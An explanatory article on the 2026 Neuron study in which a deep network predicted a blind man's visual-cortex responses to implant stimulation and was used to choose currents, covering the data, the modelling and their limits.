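# The deep-learning model that predicted visual cortex responses in the 2026 Neuron vision implant study

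## The implant, the participant and the problem the model had to solve

A cortical visual prosthesis passes small electric currents into the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. A blind person with such an implant can see spots of light, but nothing close to ordinary sight. In August 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich, the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, reported in the journal *Neuron* that a deep network could predict how one blind man's visual cortex would respond to electrical stimulation. They then used the predictions to choose currents that should produce a response they had specified, and tested those currents in the man.

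The article went online on 7 August 2026, according to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026). Pehuén Moure of both Zurich institutions, Jacob Granley of UCSB and Fabrizio Grani of the university in Elche share first authorship. Shih-Chii Liu in Zurich, Eduardo Fernández in Elche and Michael Beyeler in Santa Barbara supervised the work. This account is based on the study's abstracts and on reports by the universities and the press, not on the full article.

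### The participant and the trial

The participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a traumatic brain injury. In 2024 he received a 96-electrode array in his visual cortex at Hospital IMED Elche. Surgeons removed it after six months, as the protocol required, according to DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese press report. Members of Beyeler's laboratory travelled to Spain to test whether methods they had developed on computers would improve a real implant's performance. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* places the experiments in Fernández's laboratory at the university, but Parolari (2026), in *Un joven de 27 años perdió la vista y recibió un implante*, places them at the hospital.

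UCSB describes the work as part of a broader feasibility trial in Spain but gives no registration number. The trial is very probably CORTIVIS, which Miguel Hernández University sponsors, with Hospital IMED Elche as a collaborator. *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, gives the trial's purpose as evaluating whether electrodes inside the cortex can give profoundly blind people a limited but useful sense of vision, and gathering information on safety. The programme is small. In an abstract for the congress The Brain and The Chip (2026), the CORTIVIS neurosurgeon Pablo González-López dated the first human implantation to 2018 and described preliminary experience with five volunteers.

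### From current to a spot of light

The retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, converts light into neural signals, and the optic nerve carries them towards the brain. V1 is the first cortical area to process them, and a second area, V2, lies next to it. These areas contain a map of the visual field. Neighbouring points on the cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the scene, and the right half of the brain handles the left half of the view. This cortex can still respond after damage to the eyes or the optic nerves, and a cortical prosthesis relies on this. The approach suits people who could once see. Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues noted in a 2021 commentary, *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*, that in people who went blind early in life, other senses and mental functions probably take over the visual cortex and erase the map.

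Neurosurgeons probing the brains of awake patients discovered that applying current to the early visual areas made the patients see a flash. Such a flash is a phosphene, a spot or shape of light that a person sees without light entering the eye. The man in the *Neuron* study also saw phosphenes, which UCSB notes people sometimes compare to stars or fireworks. They do not amount to a restored view of a room. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the developers of a different cortical implant, which a third patient received in 2026, liken its crude vision to looking through the holes of a colander.

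Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Current from an electrode changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells and fibres, causing some of them to fire. It is hard to control which ones. The current can excite neurons that stimulate their neighbours as well as neurons that suppress them. It can also trigger fibres that are only passing through the area, producing activity away from the electrode. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex are closer to their targets than electrodes on its surface, and they need less than a tenth of the current.

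An electrode can record as well as stimulate. It delivers current when connected to a stimulator, and when connected to an amplifier it picks up the tiny voltages that nearby neurons produce as they fire. The array in the *Neuron* study could do both, so it could stimulate the cortex and then record the response. The stimulation pattern is the choice of which electrodes deliver current on a trial and how much each delivers. The evoked response is the activity that the array records afterwards. The array can also record before the current arrives, and this resting signal, called the pre-stimulus activity, gives a measure of the cortex's state at the time.

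### What testing by hand achieved

The Elche group had already shown how far a patient experimenter could get without a predictive model. In 2021 Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, described a 57-year-old woman whom toxic optic neuropathy, a disease of the optic nerve, had left without any perception of light for 16 years. Surgeons placed a Utah array near the border of V1 and V2 in the right half of her brain. The Utah array is a square of silicon needles, in this case 1.5 mm long and 0.4 mm apart, covering a patch of cortex 3.6 mm on a side. It stayed in for six months. (UCSB does not name the make of the 2024 array, which had the same number of channels.)

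Like many blind people, the woman saw spontaneous phosphenes, and at first she could not tell them from the ones the researchers caused. She needed two months of almost daily sessions to learn the difference and give usable answers. The team gave her 1,000 stimuli strong enough to see, mixed at random with 500 sham trials in which a tone announced a stimulus but no current flowed. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the real trials and 23 of the sham ones.

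The researchers then searched for each electrode's threshold, the weakest current that reliably produced a phosphene. They started at 1 microampere (µA, a millionth of an ampere) and doubled the current until she saw a phosphene, then narrowed the range by halving the interval. If she saw nothing at 32 µA but saw a phosphene at 64 µA, they would next try a current midway between the two. A pass through all 96 electrodes took 20 to 30 minutes. Of the 96, 88 produced phosphenes. Their mean threshold was 66.8 µA, with individual thresholds ranging from 7 µA to 128 µA, the highest current the team used.

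After measuring these thresholds, the group stimulated up to 16 electrodes together, the most their equipment allowed. The woman learned to recognise several letters, among them i, L, C, V and O, and chose correctly between two of them more than 70% of the time. Near the end of the six months, a camera on a pair of glasses controlled the electrodes directly, and she pointed to a white square in any of four positions on a screen without error in 150 trials.

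These successes came from one volunteer and about 540 hours of stimulation sessions. But the researchers could not produce every letter of the alphabet. They found the patterns that worked by trying candidates and dropping the ones she did not recognise. They found the L by accident, using two separate clusters of electrodes that nobody had expected to produce one.

### Why electrodes are not pixels

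The 2021 results count against all three assumptions behind treating a visual prosthesis as a very coarse screen: that each electrode produces its own dot in a predictable place, that the dots add up when several electrodes are on, and that the same current produces the same dot each time. In this design, a camera captures the scene, a computer reduces it to dots, and each electrode lights one dot. Beyeler says that engineers naturally want to think this way, but that the brain does not work like this.

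All of the woman's phosphenes appeared in the part of the visual field that the map of the cortex predicted, so the map holds at a large scale. It broke down at the scale of a single array. When the researchers stepped along one column of electrodes, the phosphenes jumped about instead of forming a line. Some of this disorder may come from errors in her reports, because phosphenes move with the eyes and a blind person has no outside reference for holding the eyes still. Beauchamp and colleagues urged researchers to rule out such errors before concluding that the map itself is scrambled. Even a scrambled map would be tolerable if it were fixed, because an engineer could measure each phosphene's position once and relabel the electrodes.

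Relabelling does not correct for interactions between electrodes. When the Elche team stimulated two electrodes at once, the woman saw two separate phosphenes only 23.6% of the time. Otherwise she saw one, which she rated nearly twice as large as the spot from either electrode alone. When the two stimuli were more than a quarter of a second apart, she saw two phosphenes at least 90% of the time, so the merging came from stimulating the electrodes together. Groups of four neighbouring electrodes also needed 28% less current per electrode than single ones, so single-electrode thresholds overestimate the current each electrode in a group needs. Larger patterns were even less predictable. A pattern designed as a letter produced no coherent shape, which errors in reporting position cannot easily explain.

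The response to an unchanged stimulus varied as well. In one run the researchers sent 78 µA through the same electrode ten times at two-second intervals. The first six stimuli produced no phosphene, while the last four did and raised neural firing more. Across the experiments, firing usually rose after stimulation, but in about 15% of cases it fell on some electrodes.

This is compatible with the 2021 paper's conclusion that its thresholds were "relatively stable over time", because a threshold is an average over many trials and does little to predict the next one. Even the averages drifted, with the mean threshold for single electrodes rising from 64.8 to 80.4 µA over the last four months. DeepTech lists the same difficulties in its report on the 2026 study, including responses that change from one day to the next in the same person.

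Testing every combination of electrodes would be impractical. An array of 96 electrodes contains 4,560 possible pairs, and at the pace of the 2021 threshold search, measuring every pair once would take between 16 and 24 hours, even with the same current on both electrodes. There are more than 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose 16 electrodes out of 96, without counting variations in the current on each. Even a complete set of results would describe the cortex only as it was on the days of testing.

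Better hardware would not remove the problem either. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024) describes a computer simulation of V1 that reproduced what participants in many earlier studies had seen. It concludes that the organisation of the cortex is likely to limit the quality of artificial vision for the foreseeable future. If that is right, adding electrodes without understanding how the cortex transforms their currents will bring limited improvement.

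In 2021, Beauchamp and colleagues concluded from the variability that a prosthesis might have to work in a closed loop, recording neural activity and using it to adjust the stimulation. The Elche group moved toward this in a later study in two blind people. Miguel Hernández University's *When technology begins to see* describes how the implant recorded neural activity while it stimulated. The recordings alone could not show which currents to try next, so the researchers needed a way to predict the result of a stimulation pattern they had never tested.

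### Prediction and its inverse

The *Neuron* team's predictor was a deep network, a program that passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with recorded examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training on enough examples (here several thousand stimulation trials), a network can make predictions for new inputs, unlike a table of past tests.

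The team trained this network as a forward model, a function *f*(*s*, *b*) that predicts the evoked response *r* from the stimulation pattern *s* and the pre-stimulus activity *b*. Including *b* lets the prediction for the same currents differ from one trial to the next. Because the network learns from whole patterns, it can also pick up interactions between electrodes that single-electrode tests miss.

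A prosthesis needs the opposite calculation, from a target pattern of cortical activity to the currents that should produce it. This is the inverse problem: given *b* and a target response *r*\*, find an *s* for which *f*(*s*, *b*) is as close as possible to *r*\*. The problem is trivial on a screen, where switching on the pixel in the corner produces a bright dot there. In the cortex, several different stimulation patterns may lead to nearly the same response, and for some targets no pattern may work at all. The researchers used two methods to solve it, a step-by-step search and a second network that produces a pattern at once.

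Both the forward model and its inverse stop at neural activity, so neither takes a picture as input or predicts what the man will see. The array can measure neural activity on each trial, so the team could check every prediction against a recording without relying on a person's description of a faint flash. This approach does not establish which target response would make him see a given shape.

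## What was recorded to train the network

In each trial, the array recorded the resting cortex, the implant delivered a pattern of currents, and the array recorded the evoked response. The researchers stored the pre-stimulus activity, the stimulation pattern and the response together as one example from which the network could learn *f*. The participant also reported whether he saw a phosphene, but the forward model did not have to learn his answers.

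### One trial

According to UC Santa Barbara, the resting measurement was taken immediately before each test. The timing matters because the state of the cortex changes within a fraction of a second. In *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex*, Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments in rats, and in sighted people who received magnetic pulses through the skull. The experiments suggested that the same stimulus can succeed or fail depending on when it arrives in a slow electrical rhythm of the cortex. At about 10 cycles per second, this rhythm goes from peak to trough in about 50 milliseconds (ms). A recording made a full second earlier would therefore be a poor guide to where in the cycle the current will arrive.

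The universities and the press give the order of the steps in the 2026 study but not their durations. An experiment in a monkey shows how long such steps can take. In *OMiSO*, Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2025) recorded for 250 ms from an array in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Their system took 50 ms to choose a stimulation pattern, stimulated five electrodes for 40 ms, and began measuring the response 10 ms after the current stopped.

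The current usually comes as a train of short pulses. *Beyond Sight* (Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier collaboration between the Elche and Santa Barbara groups, which used recordings from a blind person's V1. Each train in that experiment lasted 167 ms, and each pulse reversed direction partway through, which keeps charge from building up in the tissue.

In the notation of the previous section, trial *i* adds one triplet (*s<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>*) to the training data. The pattern *s<sub>i</sub>* is a list of 96 currents, with zeros for the electrodes that stay off. The two recordings are much larger. Researchers often sample each channel 30,000 times a second, according to Grani and colleagues, and at that rate 96 channels produce 2.88 million readings every second. Researchers have to choose how to reduce these readings to a manageable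 set of numbers before a network can learn from a few thousand trials.

### Why most of the patterns were random

DeepTech reports that the team recorded responses to 5,818 random stimulations and 484 structured multi-electrode ones, on 26 experimental days over about four months. The total of 6,302 is about 70 times the 90 trials in the *Beyond Sight* recordings. The new set is also far more varied, because each *Beyond Sight* trial used just one of three electrodes.

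The 6,302 trials were still few compared with the number of possible patterns. They would be enough to try each of the 4,560 pairs of electrodes once, but 96 electrodes also form 142,880 triples (96 × 95 × 94 / 6). At 242 trials a day, trying every triple once would take about 590 days of experiments, and the implant stayed in for only six months. These figures also leave out the choice of current. With just four possible levels per electrode, each triple would have 64 versions, and trying them all would take about a century of daily sessions.

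The network therefore has to generalize from a small sample, and random patterns make that sample more informative. DeepTech does not say how many electrodes each of the 5,818 random stimulations used, but suppose it was five, as in the *OMiSO* experiment. Each trial would then give some information about ten pairs of electrodes. On average, each electrode would take part in about 300 trials and each pair in about 13, alongside different electrodes each time. The same number of single-electrode trials would test each electrode about 60 times but give no information about how electrodes interact.

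Choosing patterns at random also separates causes that a planned sequence might mix up. If two electrodes were always on together, the researchers could not tell which had produced the response. If they had tested the left half of the array in the first month and the right half in the fourth, a gradual change in the cortex or the electrodes would look like a difference between the halves. Drawing patterns at random every day avoids both problems. Random patterns are also unrelated to the cortex's state at the moment of stimulation, which makes it easier to separate the effect of that state from that of the current.

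A network can predict responses to untested combinations only if the responses follow some regularity, and the monkey laboratory found one in an earlier study. In *MiSO*, Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues stimulated pairs of electrodes over nine sessions but tested only 45% of the 4,560 pairs, most of them once. They estimated that testing every pair three times would have taken more than 30 sessions. Electrodes close together on the array tended to evoke similar responses, and a network that could use this similarity made better predictions for pairs it had not been trained on.

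The visual cortex may not be equally orderly. In the Elche group's 2021 participant, neighbouring electrodes often produced phosphenes in scattered places. But she reported those positions herself, and neighbouring electrodes could still evoke similar neural activity. The 2026 network had to learn whatever regularity there was in the man's cortex.

A drawback of random sampling is that few patterns repeat. The same stimulus can evoke different responses, so researchers cannot tell from a single trial how much of a response is due to the pattern and how much to chance. A network can partly make up for this by pooling trials that share electrodes. But researchers need to repeat some patterns many times to find out how much of the variation any model could predict, and DeepTech does not report the number of repeats.

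### What structured patterns can add

Random patterns almost never form arrangements an engineer might want to use, such as a straight line. A common layout for 96 electrodes is a 10-by-10 grid without its corners. There are about 61 million ways to choose five electrodes from this grid, and only 112 of those combinations form an unbroken row or column. A set of 5,818 random five-electrode patterns would have about a 1% chance of containing even one, so researchers would have to test straight lines deliberately if they matter to a prosthesis.

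Minai and colleagues also found that responses to random pairs clustered together, which left the network with few examples of unusual responses. After three sessions of random stimulation, they used the network's predictions to look for patterns that should produce rare responses. In each of the next two sessions, they tested 80 of these patterns and 20 random ones, and they retrained the network on the enlarged set. The added examples matter because the system will later be given target responses, some of which random stimulation may rarely produce.

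Structured patterns can also serve as a test. If a network trained only on random patterns can predict the response to a line, it has learned something that applies beyond its training set. DeepTech does not describe the 484 structured patterns or say whether the team used them for training, testing or both.

### Turning voltage into a response

An electrode tip picks up the voltage from many neurons at once. The most detailed way to measure activity from this signal is spike sorting, which uses the shapes of spikes to assign each one to a neuron. Many experiments skip this step and count the spikes from all the neurons near the tip together, a measure called multi-unit activity. Granley and colleagues calculated it by keeping only frequencies between 500 and 5,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), where spikes stand out. They then counted the peaks that rose well above the average peak, in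 steps of 10 ms.

Any such cutoff discards small spikes from more distant cells, so the same researchers also computed the entire spiking activity, which has no cutoff. They filtered the signal to a similar high-frequency range, made its negative values positive and smoothed the result, so that stronger firing gave a higher curve. Their remaining measures came from the local field potential, the slower voltage changes that many cells produce together. They split it into four frequency bands between 4 and 100 Hz and tracked the strength of each.

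*Beyond Sight* compared the recordings with the internal activity of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, as it processed drawings of the phosphenes the person had seen. In the first 200 ms of stimulation, the entire spiking activity gave the strongest match, with an average correlation of 0.518. In the 200 ms after stimulation ended, only the field potential's bands below 30 Hz still matched. Only three electrodes were stimulated, so this is weak evidence about the visual cortex in general, but it shows that the choice of measure and time window can change the result within one set of recordings.

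Grani and colleagues also cite evidence that electrodes in the cortex pick up fewer reliable spikes over time, while field potentials remain more stable. The first Elche participant's recordings are consistent with this. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that their high-frequency power declined gradually over her six months with the implant, while low-frequency measures stayed stable, and attributes the decline to the cortex adapting rather than to a failing device. Whatever the cause, four months of spike recordings would probably contain a slow drift unrelated to the choice of pattern. In the monkey, raw responses to the same electrode also varied between sessions, and Minai and colleagues had to align the sessions mathematically before combining them.

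UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech both describe the data only as neural activity or cortical responses, without naming the measure that the *Neuron* team used.

### Removing the trace of the current

The stimulating current contaminates the recording, whatever the measure. Current from one electrode leaks into the recordings from the others and leaves a false signal called a stimulation artefact. *Optimal Multichannel Artifact Prediction and Removal for Neural Stimulation* notes that neural signals outside cells are typically measured in microvolts, while artefacts can reach millivolts and are often several orders of magnitude larger. An amplifier set up for microvolts may saturate, meaning that its output sticks at the maximum, and the neural signal underneath then can't be recovered.

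Granley and colleagues used hardware that disconnected the recording electrodes from the amplifier while current flowed, a technique called blanking, so the amplifier never saturated. This left short gaps in the recording, which they bridged with a smooth curve (a third-order polynomial) before filtering. The curve makes the signal continuous for the later steps, but it contains no information about what the neurons did during the gaps.

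Other methods try to remove the artefact and keep the signal. Filtering works if the two occupy different frequencies, but *Energy-Efficient Integrated Circuit Solutions Toward Miniaturized Closed-Loop Neural Interface Systems*, a hardware review, points out that they can overlap. Another approach is to work out the artefact's typical shape and subtract it. This is simplest when an experiment repeats the same stimulus many times instead of using a set of random patterns. *Signal recovery from stimulation artifacts in intracranial recordings with dictionary learning* describes a more flexible version for human brain recordings. Its algorithm builds a library of artefact shapes from many channels and subtracts the best match from each pulse.

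Researchers can also wait for the artefact to fade. In the two-electrode monkey experiments, Minai and colleagues started counting spikes 50 ms after the current stopped. This delay misses the earliest part of the response, when the neurons that the current excites directly are likely to fire. *logLIRA* describes a method for suppressing artefacts so that researchers can recover these early responses.

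Leftover artefact is a particular danger in this kind of study because its size and shape depend on which electrodes are on and how much current they carry, which is the information the network receives. A network could therefore appear to predict brain activity while partly predicting the artefact. Grani and colleagues suggested a way to tell the two apart. It assumes that an artefact grows in proportion to the current, while activity linked to perception starts to rise only above a threshold. That assumption may be too simple. *Electrical stimulus artifact cancellation and neural spike detection on large multi-electrode arrays* (Mena, Grosberg and colleagues, 2017) describes artefacts with complex, nonlinear waveforms that overlap with spikes.

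The published accounts of the 2026 study do not explain how the team removed artefacts from the recordings. However, the recorded activity was a better predictor of what the man saw than the stimulation settings were, which would be hard to explain if the recordings reflected little more than those settings.

### What the array could not record

Even a perfectly clean recording covers only a small patch of cortex. According to *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*, the 96-channel array in the 2021 participant let her see shapes within less than 4 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length. The array does not record activity that the current triggers beyond its edges. Two stimulation patterns could therefore evoke the same response on all 96 channels but different responses elsewhere. They would look the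 same in the training data, although the man might see different things.

Some of the missing activity is probably informative. Grani and colleagues describe a study in monkeys in which neurons in V4, a later visual area, directly indicated whether stimulation in V1 had been effective. An array confined to the early visual cortex cannot record that signal.

The man's cortex received no images from his eyes, so all the evoked responses in the training data came from electrical current. Researchers could not show him a picture, record the response and use it as a target for stimulation, as they can with a sighted animal.

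## How the network predicts a response

The forward model is an equation with a very large number of adjustable constants:

*r̂* = *f*(*s*, *b*; θ)

As before, *s* is the stimulation pattern and *b* is the pre-stimulus activity. *r̂* is the predicted response, *r* is the recorded response, and θ stands for the network's weights. Training changes only θ, which stays fixed afterwards.

DeepTech does not list pulse timing among the network's inputs, but timing can strongly affect which neurons respond. *Inhibitory neurons shape electrical stimulation evoked network activity* (Kozai, 2026) describes an experiment in mouse cortex that compared two stimulation patterns with the same average pulse rate and total charge, differing only in pulse spacing. Of 309 neurons, 60% responded to one pattern and not the other. A network that does not take timing as an input makes reliable predictions only for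 the timing used in its training trials.

### Training, step by step

Training usually starts with random weights, so the first predictions are worthless. The algorithm takes a recorded trial *i*, feeds *s<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* through the network, and compares the output with the response that the array recorded. The standard measure of the mismatch is the squared error. If the network predicts 14 spikes on a channel and the array recorded 9, that channel contributes 5² = 25. Adding up the channels and averaging over all *N* training trials gives a single number, the loss:

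*L*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*r<sub>i</sub>* − *f*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>*; θ)‖²

Minai and colleagues minimised this kind of error in their monkey experiments. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not say how the *Neuron* team measured the error.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights. For each weight, it calculates how quickly the loss would change if that weight increased, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In an invented example, a model with one weight, *w* = 7, and an input of 2 predicts 14, but the recorded response is 9. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (14 − 9) × 2 = 20. With a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.2 to 6.8, the prediction falls to 13.6, and the squared error drops from 25 to about 21. In a deep network, the algorithm does this for all the weights at once, working backwards from the output layer. The steps must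 be small because every trial shares the same weights, and a large correction for one trial would make the predictions for others worse. The algorithm therefore goes through the data many times.

Finally, the researchers test the network on trials they set aside before training. They often set aside two groups. They test the network on the first group repeatedly to decide when to stop training or how large to make the network, and they use the second group only once, at the end. A group that has influenced any of those decisions no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the network's error.

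A network trained on squared error predicts the average response to its inputs and does not reproduce the spread around that average. Suppose that identical inputs led to no extra spikes in half of the trials and ten in the other half. The network would predict five because that gives the lowest average squared error, even though the cortex never produces that response. To predict single trials better, the network would need inputs that distinguish the trials with no extra spikes from the trials with ten.

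### Why adding up electrodes is not enough

The simplest forward model would give each electrode a fixed effect per microampere and add the effects together. Researchers could fit this linear model by testing the electrodes one at a time. It fails when responses saturate, which can happen because neurons have a maximum firing rate and two neighbouring electrodes may excite many of the same cells. It also fails when one electrode changes the effect of another.

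The table below gives invented numbers for the extra spikes on one recording channel when only electrode A is on, when only electrode B is on, and when both are on at the same currents.

| Electrodes on | Actual response | Sum of single-electrode effects | Best linear fit to all three | Network with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6.3 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4.3 | 6 |
| A and B | 9 | 14 | 10.7 | 9 |

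Adding the single-electrode effects overestimates the response to the pair by five spikes. A linear model fitted to all three cases still predicts about 1.7 spikes too few for each electrode alone and about 1.7 too many for the pair. More data would not help, because no two fixed effects can produce 8 and 6 spikes separately and 9 together.

A hidden layer can. Its units sit between the input and the output, and each one computes a weighted sum and then applies a bend, such as replacing negative values with zero. Let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be 1 when an electrode is on and 0 when it is off. Two hidden units are enough here:

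*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 8*x*<sub>A</sub> + 6*x*<sub>B</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 8*x*<sub>A</sub> + 6*x*<sub>B</sub> − 9)

*r̂* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>

The first unit adds up the two effects. The second stays at zero until the sum passes 9, and then its value is the excess, which is subtracted from the first. With both electrodes on, the units have values of 14 and 5, so the prediction is 14 − 5 = 9. The network needs this threshold because without it, each layer would only multiply its input by a table of weights. Two such multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single one, so a network of any depth would still be a linear model.

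A unit in the network can also reproduce cases where two currents are each too weak to have an effect but strong enough together. Its threshold must lie between the effect of one current and the combined effect of both. The first Elche participant's results suggest that such cases occur, since groups of four electrodes needed less current per electrode than single electrodes did.

Real cortex contains cells that behave somewhat like *h*<sub>2</sub>. Kozai reports that one class of inhibitory neuron in mice, the somatostatin cells, became active only when the pulse rate reached about 40 Hz, while another class, the parvalbumin cells, fired early. Inhibition that starts only above some level of input makes the total response smaller than the sum of its parts. *Decoding Information Propagation from V1 to V4 during Electrical Microstimulation*, a conference poster from Universitat Pompeu Fabra,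 compared stimulation through a single contact with stimulation between two contacts and found that the choice strongly influenced how activity spread from V1 to V4. Nobody has yet reduced such effects to simple rules, and the review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* lists the rules for combining electrodes among the things still limiting visual stimulation.

An engineer could instead keep the linear model and add a separate term for every pair of electrodes. If the response is one number per channel, the 4,560 pairs would need 437,760 extra weights, and terms for all the triples would need another 13.7 million. Most of those weights would have to be estimated from very few trials or none. In the network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the electrodes, so training on one combination also changes the predictions for others. This improves those predictions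 if electrodes interact in similar ways across combinations, but makes them worse otherwise.

### Why resting activity is an input

Because the network takes *b* as an input, it does not have to assume what UC Santa Barbara calls a fixed response profile. This could improve predictions for two reasons, which *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (Bryan, Schwock and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. First, brain activity depends on what came just before it, with or without stimulation, so a busy channel will probably still be busy a moment later. Second, the effect of the current may depend on the state of the tissue when the current arrives.

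Only the second of these is state dependence in the sense that matters for choosing currents. In the notation of the forward model, the effect of a stimulation pattern is the predicted response with the current minus the predicted response without it:

*f*(*s*, *b*) − *f*(0, *b*)

In a linear model, *f*(*s*, *b*) = *Ws* + *Vb*, where *W* and *V* are tables of weights. The effect of the current is then *Ws*, which doesn't depend on *b*. The model can use resting activity to predict that a busy channel will stay busy, but using it to choose currents would give the same currents in every state. To represent a current that adds eight spikes in a quiet cortex and three in an active one (invented figures again), the model needs hidden units that combine *s* and *b*.

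Bryan and colleagues looked for this second kind of dependence in recordings from another stimulation experiment. They took each channel's value immediately before stimulation as its initial state and estimated how the signal would have continued from that state without any current. They measured the stimulation response as the difference between the actual recording and this estimate. Matching the initial state matters because an unusually high signal tends to fall by itself, and that fall could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the current. The researchers focused on the period from 5 to 30 milliseconds after stimulation began, when the response was largest. In 97.4% of channels, the response depended on the initial state to a statistically significant degree, though the dependence could still be small.

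*Pre-stimulus Brain States Predict and Control Variability in Stimulation Responses* also found, in a larger group of people, that brain activity before a pulse predicted the response to it. The researchers recorded more than 10,000 stimulations over about 320 sessions in 36 patients with epilepsy, using electrodes on the scalp and inside the brain. The most consistent predictors were how synchronised the brain's networks were, how strongly their activity was connected, and how varied the signals were over space and time. Predictions worked best in the visual and sensorimotor regions, which is encouraging for a visual prosthesis.

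The same study found that measurements of the whole brain predicted responses better than local measurements did. The array in the *Neuron* study covered only a small patch of visual cortex, so *b* probably described the man's brain state incompletely. For example, the network could account for a lapse in his attention only to the extent that the lapse changed resting activity on the 96 channels.

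An electrode array in the cortex can record neurons' spontaneous firing before a stimulus, whereas most human studies rely on slower field potentials measured from outside. The letter *Prestimulation neuronal activity predicts visual awareness of phosphene* describes this firing as one of the most direct measures of cortical excitability, meaning how readily the cortex responds. It links the firing to whether people notice a phosphene when electrodes inside the brain deliver current.

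Earlier trials can also affect *b*. In mouse experiments that Kozai summarises, neural activity rose during stimulation, then dipped below its normal level about five seconds after the current stopped. If the next trial began during such a dip, *b* would reflect the lower activity, and the model could learn what response usually follows. Without *b*, the model could not distinguish the dip's effect from random variation.

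### Fluctuation and drift

State changes like these come and go within a session. Over weeks, the average response itself can shift. Suppose that on one day the same pattern evokes 6, 10, 8, 7 and 9 spikes, and a month later it evokes 3, 7, 5, 4 and 6. The spread is the same on both days, but the average has fallen from 8 to 5. A network that cannot tell the days apart will predict about 6.5 for both, which is too low for the first day and too high for the second. (These numbers are invented too.)

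Resting activity solves this problem only if it changes along with the response. If a channel has become quieter overall, the network may be able to use that difference to distinguish a later day from an earlier one. But if the connections between cells have changed while their resting activity has not, the same *s* and *b* will lead to a different *r* on each day, and no function of *s* and *b* can predict both correctly.

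There are several reasons to expect changes of this kind. *Electrical Stimulation modulates immune cells* (Kozai, 2026) describes how the tissue around an implant reacts to it. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, become reactive within minutes of an electrode's insertion and release inflammatory signals within hours. They also appear to change the activity that stimulation produces. These early reactions matter less for data collected over four months, but slower changes also occur. When researchers in Kozai's field stimulated mice at 25 Hz for twelve weeks, nearly half of the animals developed seizure-like events after weeks in which the stimulation had looked safe. The trend followed a gradual failure of inhibition. This shows that a stable start does not guarantee later stability, though it does not show that the man's cortex changed in the same way.

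Society for Neuroscience's *How Electrical Stimulation Reorganizes the Brain* (2019) describes an experiment in which repeated sets of stimulation progressively changed the brain's response within minutes, with stronger responses in regions connected to the stimulated site. Collecting training data could therefore change the brain that the data describe. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Elche group, reports that visual function improved after microstimulation of the human occipital cortex, which contains V1. One possible explanation is that the stimulation caused lasting changes in the cortex.

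Research on how the human visual cortex changes across stimulation sessions is very recent. The Brain and the Chip's *Poster Abstracts* (2026) lists a poster by Adrián Villamarín-Ortiz at the October 2026 congress in Elche, "Network State Predicts Bidirectional Reconfiguration Across Intracortical Stimulation Sessions in Human Visual Cortex". "Bidirectional" means that the changes go both ways, so correcting for a steady decline would not be enough. If the state of the network does predict these changes, a forward model given resting activity could anticipate some of them. *Long-term changes in functional connectivity predict responses to intracranial stimulation* (2021) similarly linked gradual changes in how brain regions work together to the effects of stimulation.

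To deal with drift, Minai and colleagues used trials without stimulation to reduce each session's recordings to a few shared factors, which describe how the electrodes' activity rises and falls together. They then rotated each session's factors to match those of a reference session, relying on electrodes that had stayed stable between the two. This corrects for changes in how the array picks up activity, but not for changes in how the cortex responds to current. Those can occur even within a session, so their system also kept updating itself with new responses during the experiment, which significantly improved its choice of patterns.

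Updating the network takes new trials, and a user would not want to provide hundreds of them every morning. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) concerns two techniques that can reduce the number needed. Pretraining trains the network on other data, such as earlier sessions, before it is trained on the new trials. Meta-learning trains it across many sessions specifically to adapt quickly from a few examples.

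UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not report whether the *Neuron* team aligned its recordings across the 26 days, retrained the network during that period, or gave it any information about the date. UC Santa Barbara says using resting activity could be a step toward prostheses that stay reliable as responses vary from day to day. This is a reasonable hope for the part of the drift that can be detected in resting activity.

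### A large network and a few thousand trials

DeepTech reports that the network has about 1.2 million parameters, which are the weights and the constants that each unit adds to its sum. Neither DeepTech nor the university describes how the layers are arranged. One hypothetical layout, with 96 currents and 96 resting measurements as inputs, two hidden layers of 960 units each, and 96 predicted values as outputs, would have 1,200,096 parameters. Many other layouts would have about the same total.

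The network has roughly 206 parameters for each of the 5,818 random stimulations, so it could overfit, meaning it could fit chance variation in its training data and then predict new data badly. The pre-stimulus activity adds to this risk. A detailed resting recording almost never repeats exactly, so a network could in principle use it to identify the trial and store the recorded response, including chance variation. Its training error would then be close to zero even though it had learned nothing about the cortex.

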